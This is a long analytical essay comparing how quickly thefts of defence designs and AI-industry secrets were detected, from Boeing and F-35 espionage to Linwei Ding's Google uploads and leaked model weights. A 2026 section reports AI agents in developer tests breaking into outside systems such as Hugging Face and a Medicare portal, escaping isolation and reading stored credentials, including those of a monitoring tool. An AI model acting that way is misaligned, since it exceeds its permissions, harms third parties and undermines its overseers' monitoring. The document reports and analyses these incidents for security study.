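They then searched Chung's rubbish, and in August and September 2006 they found more than 1,000 pages of Boeing documents hidden inside Chinese-language newspapers. On 11 September they searched his home with his consent and found about 300,000 pages, most of them in binders in an unfinished storage space under the house. The papers covered the shuttle, the Delta IV rocket, the F-15 fighter, the B-52 bomber, the Chinook helicopter, the International Space Station and the X-37 experimental spaceplane.

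Nobody proved that most of these pages had reached China. Prosecutors based the six main charges on six documents, which they argued were trade secrets. Four concerned a new antenna that Boeing had considered for the shuttle. The other two described the equipment that pulls the fuel lines away from a Delta IV rocket in less than a second at launch. Boeing's engineers had spent five years and nearly $50 million developing that equipment. The trial judge did not believe Chung's claims that he was planning to write a book and that his supervisor had let him take papers home.

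SpaceNews reported that a grand jury indicted Chung on 6 February 2008 and that the FBI arrested him five days later. The trial judge sentenced him to 188 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former Boeing Engineer Sentenced to Nearly 16 Years in Prison* (2012). Mak had received more than 24 years.

| | W-88 | Chung |
|---|---|---|
| First transfer | Unknown, probably by 1988 | 1985 |
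| First indication | 1995, possibly 1992 from the Chinese tests | June 2006, in Gu's letter |
| Recognition | 1995 | August 2006 |
| Identification | | June 2006 |
| Disclosure | March 1999 | February 2008 |
| Detection lag | At least 7 years | About 21 years |

As with Lang, investigators had Chung's name before they could establish what he had taken. The 21-year delay applies to the material he supplied in 1985. He downloaded many of the shuttle specifications in 2002 and 2003, and the FBI discovered this copying three or four years later.

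### The checks that could have caught Chung earlier

Boeing's guards checked employees' identity at the entrance, and the company reserved the right to search their bags and cars, but bag searches would probably not have stopped Chung. If he took his 300,000 pages home at a steady rate over the 33 years from 1973, he carried about 36 pages each working day. Several Boeing engineers testified that they sometimes took work home for a few days, so a guard who found a few dozen pages in a briefcase would have had little reason to object.

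An inventory of the most sensitive papers would have had a better chance of exposing the theft. Boeing did not allow printed copies of the Delta IV documents out of the building and required its staff to lock them up at night, but Chung had two of them at home. A regular count might have revealed that copies were missing, but only if he had taken numbered copies and not made his own.

Boeing had another chance to discover the theft during an office move in 1999. Chung's supervisor told the engineers to pack their documents for the new office, send them to storage or put them in bins for disposal. Chung reported that he had 14 boxes ready for storage. In their findings, the courts did not mention anyone checking what went into the boxes or whether the discarded papers reached the bins.

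By 2002 Boeing had a much better chance to catch him, because he was taking documents from a restricted database. Between learning that the company would lay him off and leaving for China on 25 September, he printed 514 shuttle specifications. The pages carried a user name, date and time, which he later covered with correction fluid on many of them. A simple report of how much each user had printed would have shown that an engineer about to lose his job had printed hundreds of specifications. Boeing instead brought him back as a contractor in 2003, after the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, and he downloaded more that autumn.

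Such a report would still have come 17 years after the first theft. Only a check on his foreign contacts could have exposed him near the beginning. Because Chung held a clearance, he had to disclose foreign travel and meetings with foreign officials. The court records do not show what he disclosed about the 1985 trip. If he reported it, a security officer could have asked why a shuttle engineer was visiting Chinese aircraft plants. If he concealed it, comparing his travel records with his declarations would have revealed the omission, possibly before he sent the B-1 manuals.

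## F-35 data taken from contractors' networks

The F-35 Lightning II, or Joint Strike Fighter, is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin developed for the American armed forces and eight partner countries. Lockheed depends on other large contractors, such as BAE Systems and Northrop Grumman, and on many smaller suppliers, so many companies hold part of the design on their computers. Intruders who broke into these companies' networks could, without entering a building, copy far more than the about 300,000 pages that Dongfan Chung took home over three decades.

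In 2001 a petty thief in London stole a British officer's laptop that held details of the F-35's progress, according to The Conversation. The officer could see that his laptop was gone, whereas the later intruders in contractors' networks left every file in place.

### The report of April 2009

On 21 April 2009 Gorman, Cole and Dreazen reported in The Wall Street Journal that spies had repeatedly broken into the F-35 programme and copied several terabytes of data on the aircraft's design and electronics. Six unnamed current and former officials confirmed the break-ins. People familiar with the matter said the intrusions went back at least to 2007 and that investigators were still finding evidence of new ones into 2008.

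The spies got in through weaknesses in the networks of two or three contractors. At least one breach seems to have occurred in Turkey and another allied country. The spies also got into the system that diagnoses the aircraft's maintenance problems in flight. They did not reach the most sensitive material, which the programme kept on computers not connected to the internet. A former Pentagon official said the military had since carried out a thorough cleanup.

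Joel Brenner, the American counterintelligence chief, had made part of this public before the Journal did. Earlier that month he had told a business audience in Austin, Texas, that spies had compromised fighter programmes, but few people seem to have noticed.

According to Shane Harris's book *@War* (2014), as summarised by The Conversation, the intruders were at work for months before anyone noticed. The Air Force established that the data had not come from a military computer, so it turned to the contractors and sent its own hacker to Lockheed. There he was met by the company's lawyers rather than by the people in charge of building the aircraft. Senior generals had to demand cooperation before investigators found that spies had broken into Lockheed's network repeatedly. The investigators could not say exactly how many times. If Harris is right, the Air Force knew that it had lost data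 before it knew where the data had come from, and Lockheed slowed down the search.

The Journal reported that investigators traced the intrusions with a "high level of certainty" to Chinese internet addresses and to digital fingerprints from earlier attacks, but this doesn't establish who was responsible. Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project* quotes Dorothy Denning, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, who doubted that investigators could find out without China's help and pointed out that someone else could have hacked computers in China to make the country look guilty.

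### What officials denied and what they confirmed

Hours after the article appeared, the Pentagon spokesman Bryan Whitman said he was "not aware of any specific concerns", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did hackers break into a top-secret USAF program?* But Fox News' *Official*, published the same day, quotes an anonymous senior defence official who confirmed that hackers had breached the programme nearly two years earlier, but said they had not compromised any classified information.

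A Lockheed official first called reports of successful attacks on the programme incorrect. The company then said that "to our knowledge there has never been any classified information breach". As Fox News noted, this did not deny a breach of unclassified files. The Journal had not claimed that anyone took classified files, so Lockheed's second statement and the Journal's story could both be true.

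Even when stolen drawings and manuals are unclassified, engineers can learn a lot from thousands of them, especially if they have the complete set.

As far as the record shows, four years passed before a named official publicly confirmed a theft of F-35 data. On 19 June 2013 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told senators he was "reasonably confident" that the programme's classified information was well protected but "not at all confident" about the rest (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2014* (2013)). "A lot of that is being stolen right now," he added, according to Alexander's Reuters report, *Theft of F-35 data let rivals catch up*. Breaking Defense (2013) correctly treated this as an admission that hackers had taken F-35 data, but Kendall gave no dates or quantities. He was also speaking of thefts then under way,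 so his testimony confirms very little about 2007.

It also seems inconsistent with what other officials had said two months earlier. In April 2013 Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, who ran the programme, told a different Senate subcommittee that he was "not that confident" about security at the companies building the aircraft. Military officials and industry executives then told Reuters that they knew of no specific, recent loss of F-35 data that could have prompted the remark, according to Business Recorder. Perhaps someone discovered a theft that spring, but I think it more likely that reporters were speaking to officials who didn't know about the thefts.

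### How encryption hid what the thieves took

The officials who spoke to the Journal could roughly estimate how much data the spies had stolen but could not list what it included. The spies had installed software that encrypted the data as they stole it.

A company that records the traffic leaving its network can normally go back and read what left. If an intruder first encrypts the files with a key that only he has, the recording still shows when the data left, where it went and how much there was, but the contents are unreadable. Investigators then have to search the computers for traces of which files the intruder collected, and those traces may be gone by the time anyone looks.

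Even the reported size is a poor guide to how much information the thieves took, because intruders can compress files before sending them. In an Australian case from 2016, intruders compressed about 30 gigabytes of files to 8 gigabytes. If the Journal's "several terabytes" came from a count of network traffic, the thieves may have taken much more. The files may also have included many copies of the same manuals.

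Officials were more certain about what the spies had not taken, because the programme kept sensitive files on computers that weren't connected to the internet, so the spies could not have copied them remotely. That holds only if everybody followed the arrangement. An engineer who moved a sensitive file to a connected computer, as Wen Ho Lee had done at Los Alamos, would have put it within the spies' reach.

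American analysts knew roughly how the F-35 data had left the contractors' networks but could not read it, whereas in the W-88 inquiry they could read the stolen information and had no idea how it had got out.

### The long intrusion at BAE Systems

BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company and one of the F-35's main contractors, declined to comment on the Journal's report. Three years later, the Sunday Times article *Chinese steal F-35 secrets from BAE* (2012) reported that Chinese hackers had exploited weaknesses in the company's defences to take large amounts of data on the aircraft.

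Late in 2011, a senior BAE executive told security experts at a private dinner in London that Chinese attackers had targeted the company for 18 months and obtained plans of one of its latest fighters. One guest told the newspaper that the executive "seemed genuinely concerned" that the attack had gone undetected for so long. Another guest, Anthony Glees, director of a centre for security and intelligence studies, found it unsettling that GCHQ, the British eavesdropping agency, had not spotted it.

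According to the article, the attack was uncovered nearly three years before March 2012, or around the middle of 2009. Counting back 18 months puts its start at about the end of 2007. These dates are rough because they rest on a newspaper's summary and a dinner guest's memory of what he heard. Nobody has said publicly who discovered the intrusion or how. Alert 5's *Chinese hackers stole F-35 data from BAE Systems* reports that an unnamed American official confirmed that hackers had compromised BAE's part of the programme but said they had stolen data on only some aspects of the aircraft.

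The dates overlap with those of the intrusions in the Journal's report, and BAE may well have been one of the two or three contractors the report did not name. If so, the 2012 story belatedly described part of the same theft.

The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal auditor, had given an earlier warning about BAE in a March 2008 report on security in the F-35 programme. Think Defence's *F35 Hacked! (and other creative headlines)* (2009) describes the report's main concern as a lack of access to BAE's security records, which meant that someone might have compromised information. BAE protested, and the inspector general withdrew the report in October 2008. Defense Industry Daily's *Reports of Cyberthefts From F-35 Program* quotes the reason as a lack of "sufficient appropriate evidence".

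If the dinner guests had the dates right, the inspector general issued and withdrew the report while Chinese hackers were inside BAE's network. The auditors had not found a theft, so Think Defence was fair to call it "somewhat of a leap" to suspect a breach because records were missing. But without those records the auditors could not have told whether the network was secure, so withdrawing the report should not have reassured anybody. Gus Weiss had the same difficulty with Soviet collection in the 1970s.

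The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had also publicised weaknesses in the programme's security in 2008. After the Journal's report, it claimed that people inside the system had repeatedly tried to raise the alarm (Project On Government Oversight's *News Reports Confirm POGO's Exposure of Computer Spies*). Their warnings, too, seem to have been about poor oversight rather than a theft.

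### Su Bin's emails

Su Bin, who also called himself Stephen Su, owned a small Chinese company, Lode-Tech, that made cable harnesses for aircraft. He travelled often to the United States and Canada and made friends at much larger aerospace companies. He also chose targets for two hackers in China, and later admitted to conspiring with them from October 2008 to March 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’*.

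On 6 August 2009 Su emailed the hackers a password-protected spreadsheet with the contact details and positions of about 80 engineers and other staff on a military project. The subject line was "My Cell Phone Number", and the FBI later worked out that the hackers could get the password from it (The Daily Beast's *The Chinese Businessman Who Conned U.S. Defense Contractors*). Four months later Su sent the names of four executives at another company under the subject line "Target".

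The hackers then sent staff at the companies emails that appeared to come from colleagues or business contacts. Clicking on a link or opening an attachment in these emails connected the employee's computer to one the hackers controlled, which let them explore the company's network. One hacker emailed Su lists of the files and folders he had found, and Su told him which to steal. Su later translated some of the stolen material into Chinese. Some of the group's reports were addressed to the Second Department of the Chinese army's General Staff, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*.

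The hackers' biggest success was stealing data on the Boeing C-17, a military transport aircraft. They probably first got into Boeing's network between 14 January and 20 March 2010, according to *Chinese Executive charged of hacking on Boeing and other defense contractors* (Paganini, 2014). The hackers described an internal network of 18 domains and 10,000 computers, which they explored by "painstaking labor and slow groping". They moved around the network to avoid detection and sent the data out through servers in at least three countries, making sure that one of them was on bad terms with the United States.

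The hackers collected the stolen data in what they called machine rooms in Hong Kong and Macao. Someone then carried the files across the border by hand instead of sending them over a network. Nikolaus Ritter had also needed a courier for the bombsight drawings.

The group hid its traffic carefully, but it also wrote down what it had done. The Register (2014) quotes FBI agent Noel Neeman's statement that emails from January 2010 contained a long list of C-17 files that matched Boeing's folders "in extensive detail". With that list, investigators could tell which files the hackers had reached without decrypting anything. The emails also contained the hackers' claims about what they had taken, so the FBI had much of the information that the F-35 investigators had lacked.

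Boeing learned of the intrusion from the government, which it thanked after Su's arrest for bringing a "potential compromise" to its attention, according to Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014). What first alerted the government is not public. Sciutto (2019), in *The Shadow War*, writes that FBI analysts followed the electronic trail through several countries back to Su, which suggests that they started from the hacking and found the emails later. He also writes that the group had access to Boeing's network for three years before anyone discovered the intrusion.

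Those three years are a dwell time rather than a detection lag, but the two are probably close here because the hackers took C-17 data in 2010, the year they got in. Counting three years from the break-in puts the discovery around the beginning of 2013, at least a year before the conspiracy ended. The FBI may have been watching the group during that time, as it had watched Hermann Lang, or it may have needed the time to work out who Su was.

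The hackers claimed to have taken 630,000 C-17 files, totaling 65 gigabytes. Kidwell's *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, a history by the Air Force's investigative service, states the number of files as fact. Neeman warned that the group's success "could have been exaggerated". Su and his partners had a reason to exaggerate, because they were trying to sell the files to Chinese aircraft companies and were unhappy with the price. Su complained in one email, "They are too stingy!" The hackers' own account is excellent evidence that they stole files, but the amount they claimed needs checking.

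The group took much less data on the fighters than on the C-17. The Register mentions about 220 megabytes on the F-22, another Lockheed stealth fighter, and Nextgov calls the F-22 and F-35 material comparatively small. Sciutto writes of tens of thousands of files, and Bob Anderson, a former head of counterintelligence at the FBI, told him that the F-35 loss was "a huge problem". These descriptions may be compatible, since a small amount of data can contain important files. But the FBI did not explain in its complaint how the group got the fighter data, so nobody outside the investigation can say how long that theft went unnoticed. The three-year figure for Boeing applies only to the C-17.

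Kidwell acknowledges that much of the stolen material was not classified or even subject to export controls, but says that together it allowed China to reverse engineer many aircraft components. Her statement is the best official support for the view that losing unclassified F-35 files was serious, though her agency had helped the prosecution estimate the value of the theft.

Canadian police arrested Su on 28 June 2014, and a court in Los Angeles unsealed the charges on 10 July. He pleaded guilty in March 2016 and was sentenced to 46 months in prison that July. Anderson told Sciutto that the FBI's cyber division knew of perhaps 10% or less of intrusions like this one. That figure is an experienced investigator's impression, since Anderson can't have counted the intrusions the division didn't know about.

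### The Australian subcontractor

The shortest delay was at one of the worst-defended victims, an Australian aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees and one person looking after its computers. The firm was four levels of subcontracting below the main contractors. An intruder got into its network in July 2016. iTnews gives a long account of the case, based on a talk by Mitchell Clarke of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence agency.

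Clarke said the intrusion involved "no amazing tradecraft." The intruder entered through an outdated helpdesk server and found that every computer in the firm had an administrator account with the same name and password. Soon he could read the chief engineer's email. He packed about 30 gigabytes of files into two encrypted archives, disguised them as pictures, put them in a folder he could reach from the web and downloaded them. The files included data on the F-35, the P-8 patrol aircraft, the C-130 transport, a guided bomb and some Australian naval ships.

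An undisclosed "partner organisation" noticed the activity in July, but legal hurdles kept it from telling the ASD until early November. When officials from the ASD and CERT Australia, the government's computer emergency team, visited the firm, the staff didn't believe them. The staff called both organisations' hotlines to check, and both organisations told them that nobody was coming and that it was "definitely a scam". The ASD named the intruder "Alf" after a character in the soap opera *Home and Away*, and called the months before the ASD arrived "Alf's Mystery Happy Fun Time", according to The New Daily (2017).

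Nine hours after the intruder stole passwords from the server that controlled the firm's logins, the server crashed, and Windows saved a record that contained output from his password-stealing tool. The firm had this evidence all along, but apparently nobody there looked at it.

The ASD knew from the partner that 8 gigabytes of encrypted data had left, but not what was in it. The F-35 investigators had the same problem in 2009, but the ASD solved it by luck. The server that sent the data had been running ever since and did very little work, so its memory still held the command that packed the files, which named the folder the files came from. A restart would have erased the command. Clarke said that investigators often finish a case without knowing what, if anything, an intruder took.

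The intruder was still active on the network when the authorities found him, according to l33tdawg (2017), who quotes the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The ASD began repairs in December. Clarke advises victims to leave an intruder alone until investigators understand what he has done, because removing him too soon alerts him and can destroy evidence.

The government mentioned the breach without much detail in a report on 10 October 2017, and Clarke described it at a conference the next day, according to Zeus News' *Secret F-35, P-8, C-130 data stolen in Australian defence contractor hack*. A spokesman for the F-35 programme said the breach had not compromised any classified data (Morris, 2017, *Hackers Stole Restricted F-35 Data From an Australian Contractor*). Investigators believed a state or an experienced hacking group was responsible, but the defence industry minister, Christopher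 Pyne, said he didn't know who had done it.

Paperwork caused most of the four-month delay. If the partner was an American agency, part of the government that owned the F-35 design knew of the intrusion in the month it began, while the firm that had lost the files did not. When hundreds of companies share a design, its theft has several victims, and each can take a different amount of time to discover it.

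### Whether the F-35 theft was recognised late

| | F-35 intrusions reported in 2009 | BAE Systems | Su Bin's group (C-17 files) | Australian subcontractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First transfer | 2007 or earlier | About the end of 2007 | 2010 | July to November 2016 |
| First indication | 2007 or 2008 | Unknown | About 2013 | By November 2016, in the firm's own servers |
| Who noticed | Apparently the Air Force | Unknown | The US government | An undisclosed partner organisation |
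| Recognition | 2007 or 2008 | About mid-2009 | About 2013 | November 2016 |
| Identification | Contractors' networks by April 2009, thief unproven | Unknown | By June 2014 | Route by the end of 2016, thief unknown |
| Disclosure | April 2009 | March 2012 | July 2014 | October 2017 |
| Detection lag | Probably months | Up to about 18 months | About 3 years | Up to 4 months |

By the time the Journal reported the F-35 theft in April 2009, investigators had traced the intrusions and the military had reportedly finished its cleanup. The public learned of the theft late, since the anonymous official's "nearly two years" puts the breach in about the middle of 2007. That delay does not show that the United States recognised the theft late, as is commonly said.

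The authorities' own delay was probably much shorter. The Journal's wording suggests that investigators had started finding evidence by early 2008, and Harris says the intruders had been at work for months, not years, before anyone noticed. Together, these accounts suggest that investigators detected the earliest intrusions they found in less than a year.

That estimate could easily be wrong. The Journal's sources said the intrusions began in 2007 or earlier, but investigators can trace an intruder back only as far as the surviving records go. In the Australian case, they had a year of monthly backups, enough to cover an intrusion that was a few months old. If the F-35 spies got in before the contractors' oldest logs began, the theft would seem more recent than it was.

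The official record gives no date on which the Pentagon concluded that someone had stolen F-35 designs. It consists of an inspector general's report that its own office withdrew, a spokesman's statement that he knew of no specific concerns, an anonymous confirmation of a breach and Kendall's remark about thefts in 2013. The charge of late discovery is more justified against BAE, if the executive's figure of 18 months is right.

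After discovering the break-in, the Pentagon was still far from knowing which designs it had lost. The Air Force could close the route the intruders had used, but the encryption had hidden which files they took, so the Air Force could not judge which parts of the aircraft an enemy now understood.

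## Thefts and breaches at AI developers

Investigators of the F-35 break-ins could see that data had left the contractors' networks but could not read it. Google had much better evidence against Linwei Ding, a software engineer who began copying its confidential files on AI chips and data centres in May 2022. Its logs recorded what he uploaded, but Google took 19 months to understand what he had done.

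Ding took plans for the machines that train and run AI models, not the model weights. This makes his case the closest parallel in the AI industry to the theft of weapon designs.

### Linwei Ding's uploads from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helped its graphics chips run AI work efficiently, so he had permission to see much of what he later copied. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he pasted the contents of Google files into a note-taking application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The conversion helped him get past a Google system that monitored certain transfers for confidential data.

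The uploads began on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, and in February 2025 the US Department of Justice raised the number to more than 1,000. The files described Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

Ding did not tell Google that he was also involved with two Chinese technology companies. Soon after the uploads began, the head of Rongshu, a young company, offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent the winter of 2022–23 in China and met investors there on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which he presented at an investor conference in Beijing on 24 November. A Zhisuan document from that week mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and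 added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google first noticed Ding's activity on or after 2 December 2023, the day he uploaded more files to a second personal account. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the hundreds of files he had copied earlier. On 14 December he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

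The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He must therefore have downloaded them after signing the statement.

On about 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. The indictment doesn't say who told the company. Google locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance while Ding was in China. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, and later arrested him in Newark, California. Fortune (2024) reported the charges on 6 March.

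Google therefore took at most six days to notice the December upload, and 19 months to notice the first of the earlier ones. The public record does not explain the difference. Perhaps Ding was less careful the second time, or Google had improved its monitoring.

The three weeks between the interview and the discovery are harder to excuse. By 8 December an employee had admitted moving company files to a private account, and Google accepted his word that he had deleted them. When its investigators finally searched his earlier activity, they seem to have found the uploads almost at once. They could have searched it three weeks earlier, before he downloaded the files and bought his ticket. The FBI made a similar mistake in 1947 when it interviewed two of Joel Barr's three references but not the third, Julius Rosenberg.

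Google changed its mind because it learned what Ding was doing outside the company. If he had courted his investors privately, Google might have found the evidence in the logs much later, though his resignation could have prompted the same search.

A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The FBI called it the first conviction on espionage charges related to AI, but a judge later threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported the decision on 20 August. In the order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government.

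The trade-secret convictions stood. The judge sentenced Ding on 1 September to a day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

As far as the courts have established, Ding was an engineer who wanted to start a company. He advertised his knowledge of Google's platform to strangers and stole again after seven months without trouble. A trained spy would probably have done neither, so this case gives little reason to expect that Google would catch a trained spy within 19 months.

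### Two leaks of model weights

Developers have also lost weights themselves, but in the two best-known cases they found out because somebody put the copy on the internet.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could then download them.

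The episode took a week, but that is weak evidence of how well Meta could detect a theft. Meta had deliberately sent the weights to many people outside the company and could not watch all their computers. If a researcher had passed a copy to just one other person, Meta would have seen no sign of it.

The second leak involved Mistral, a French AI company. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Three days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise its model.

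Nobody has said when that employee made the copy. Mistral built the model on Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, so an unauthorised copy cannot have existed for much more than six months before the leak. The lag was a few days if the employee copied the files in order to post them. It was longer if he first kept them for a while or gave them to a friend, and Mistral may not know how much longer.

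These leaks are poor evidence of how soon a developer would discover a secret theft. Both leakers wanted other people to have the models, whereas a government or competitor that stole weights would want to keep them from others and could run the model on its own computers without publishing anything. The leaks also started from copies that the developers had given to outsiders. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can at least monitor who reads them.

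### The breach of OpenAI's internal forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The New York Times revealed this on 4 July 2024. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI built and stored its models.

OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023, so they must have discovered it within about four months. The 15 months between then and the article were a delay in public disclosure. The executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners, and they did not inform the FBI because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

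They may have been right about him, but they have not published their evidence. The FBI might have been able to test their belief by comparing the intrusion with others it knew about.

| | Ding's first uploads | Ding's last upload | LLaMA | Mistral's model | OpenAI's forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First transfer | 21 May 2022 | 2 December 2023 | By 3 March 2023 | By 28 January 2024 | Early 2023 |
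| First indication | May 2022, in Google's logs | By 8 December 2023 | March 2023 | January 2024 | By April 2023 |
| Recognition | About 29 December 2023 | By 8 December 2023 | March 2023 | By 31 January 2024 | By April 2023 |
| Identification | About 29 December 2023 | By 8 December 2023 | Not publicly known | By 31 January 2024 | Not publicly known |
| Disclosure | March 2024 | March 2024 | 3 March 2023 | 28 January 2024 | 4 July 2024 |
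| Detection lag | 19 months | Up to 6 days | Up to a week | Probably days | Up to about 4 months |

### AI agents that entered other organisations' systems

In 2026 several developers found that their own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, had entered outside computer systems without permission. None of these incidents was a theft of weights, but they are useful evidence about detection because the agents were running on the developers' own computers. A developer that takes weeks to notice its own agents breaking into another network may also be slow to notice an outsider who is trying to hide.

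The best-documented incident began during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. The AI agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July 2026, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to a timeline relayed by the blogger Dubach. By then the agents had downloaded four private collections of code.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses language models to sort through its security data, and that several signals together revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face then had other AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, which it says took hours instead of days.

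Two days is very fast compared with the older cases, but Hugging Face evidently thought it could have been faster. The break-in started on a Saturday, and one of the company's remedies was to ensure that serious alerts reach staff within minutes "any day of the week". The agents were also conspicuous. An intruder willing to wait a month for a single file would have produced far fewer signals for the software to combine.

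Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI did not know either, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

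Hugging Face recognised the intrusion a week before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI had also had several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent that was supposed to be isolated exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, which staff traced to the agents, but they decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an incident. Its leaders did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

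The attack on Hugging Face had not happened yet, so none of this was evidence of it. As with the warnings about Rosenberg's engineers, different people each dealt with the immediate problem. The team that had seen the messages in May had information that the leaders of the July response needed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company already had software to monitor its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, which a human thief would not do. But the estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring.

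The agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. A hostile intruder with the same access might have tried to interfere with the alerts, which is another reason to be cautious about monitoring.

Developers took longer to report the other incidents. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April. Google confirmed in September that a Gemini model had entered an outside system in May. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted other companies to review their records. If so, the evidence had been in those records for months.

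The dates for Anthropic and Google give only an upper limit on how long detection took, because a company may know about an incident for some time before disclosing it. For an incident in Australia, detection and disclosure can be dated separately. On 18 June an agent entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent's developer learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 12 weeks after the intrusion. Somebody else knew about the intrusion before the victim did, as with the Australian subcontractor that lost F-35 files.

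| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents entered | 11 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 | From April 2026 | May 2026 |
| Developer knew | 20 July | August | By 30 July | By September |
| Victim knew | By 13 July | 10 September | By 30 July, presumably | By September, presumably |
| Time until the developer knew | 9 days | 6 to 11 weeks | Up to 4 months | Up to 5 months |

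### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

As of late November 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights (a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time). The espionage cases reported that autumn did not involve this kind of theft.

On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom it accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The recorder had been there for days before anyone found it, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a Vox article. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights or source code. His lawyer pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only with illegal recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign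 government, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

A recorder is easier to discover than a copied file because someone has to leave the recorder in the room. OpenAI's statement about the weights is reassuring only to the extent that its records would reveal improper access. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who described very loose controls. Anyone with access to the company's code could also see the technical details of many of its projects.

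Loose controls make a theft easier to commit and harder to notice. If hundreds of people are allowed to read a document, a log entry showing that one of them did so looks innocent, as did William Perl's signed receipt for the papers in von Kármán's safe. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and in August one of its executives moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

Two other intrusions that year were worryingly quick. Lebanon24 reports that a start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal messaging system in less than 12 hours, and that hackers who look for weaknesses to report them reached OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts within 72 hours. The summary mentions no loss of model weights in either case. But a company that took six days to notice, as Google may have with Ding's last upload, would have been too late to stop either group.

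Reports that Chinese companies have copied American models usually refer to distillation, which means asking a model many questions and training another model on its answers. In September, three American agencies warned that six firms in China had done this on an industrial scale to models including Claude, GPT and Gemini, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The weights stay on the developer's servers during distillation. The questions pass through the developer's own service, so the developer can keep a record of every one, while victims of a quiet file theft can't count on having such a record.

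Distillation makes the theft of weights harder to recognise from its results. If a rival releases a model that behaves suspiciously like Claude, the rival's engineers may have trained it on Claude's answers without having Claude's weights.

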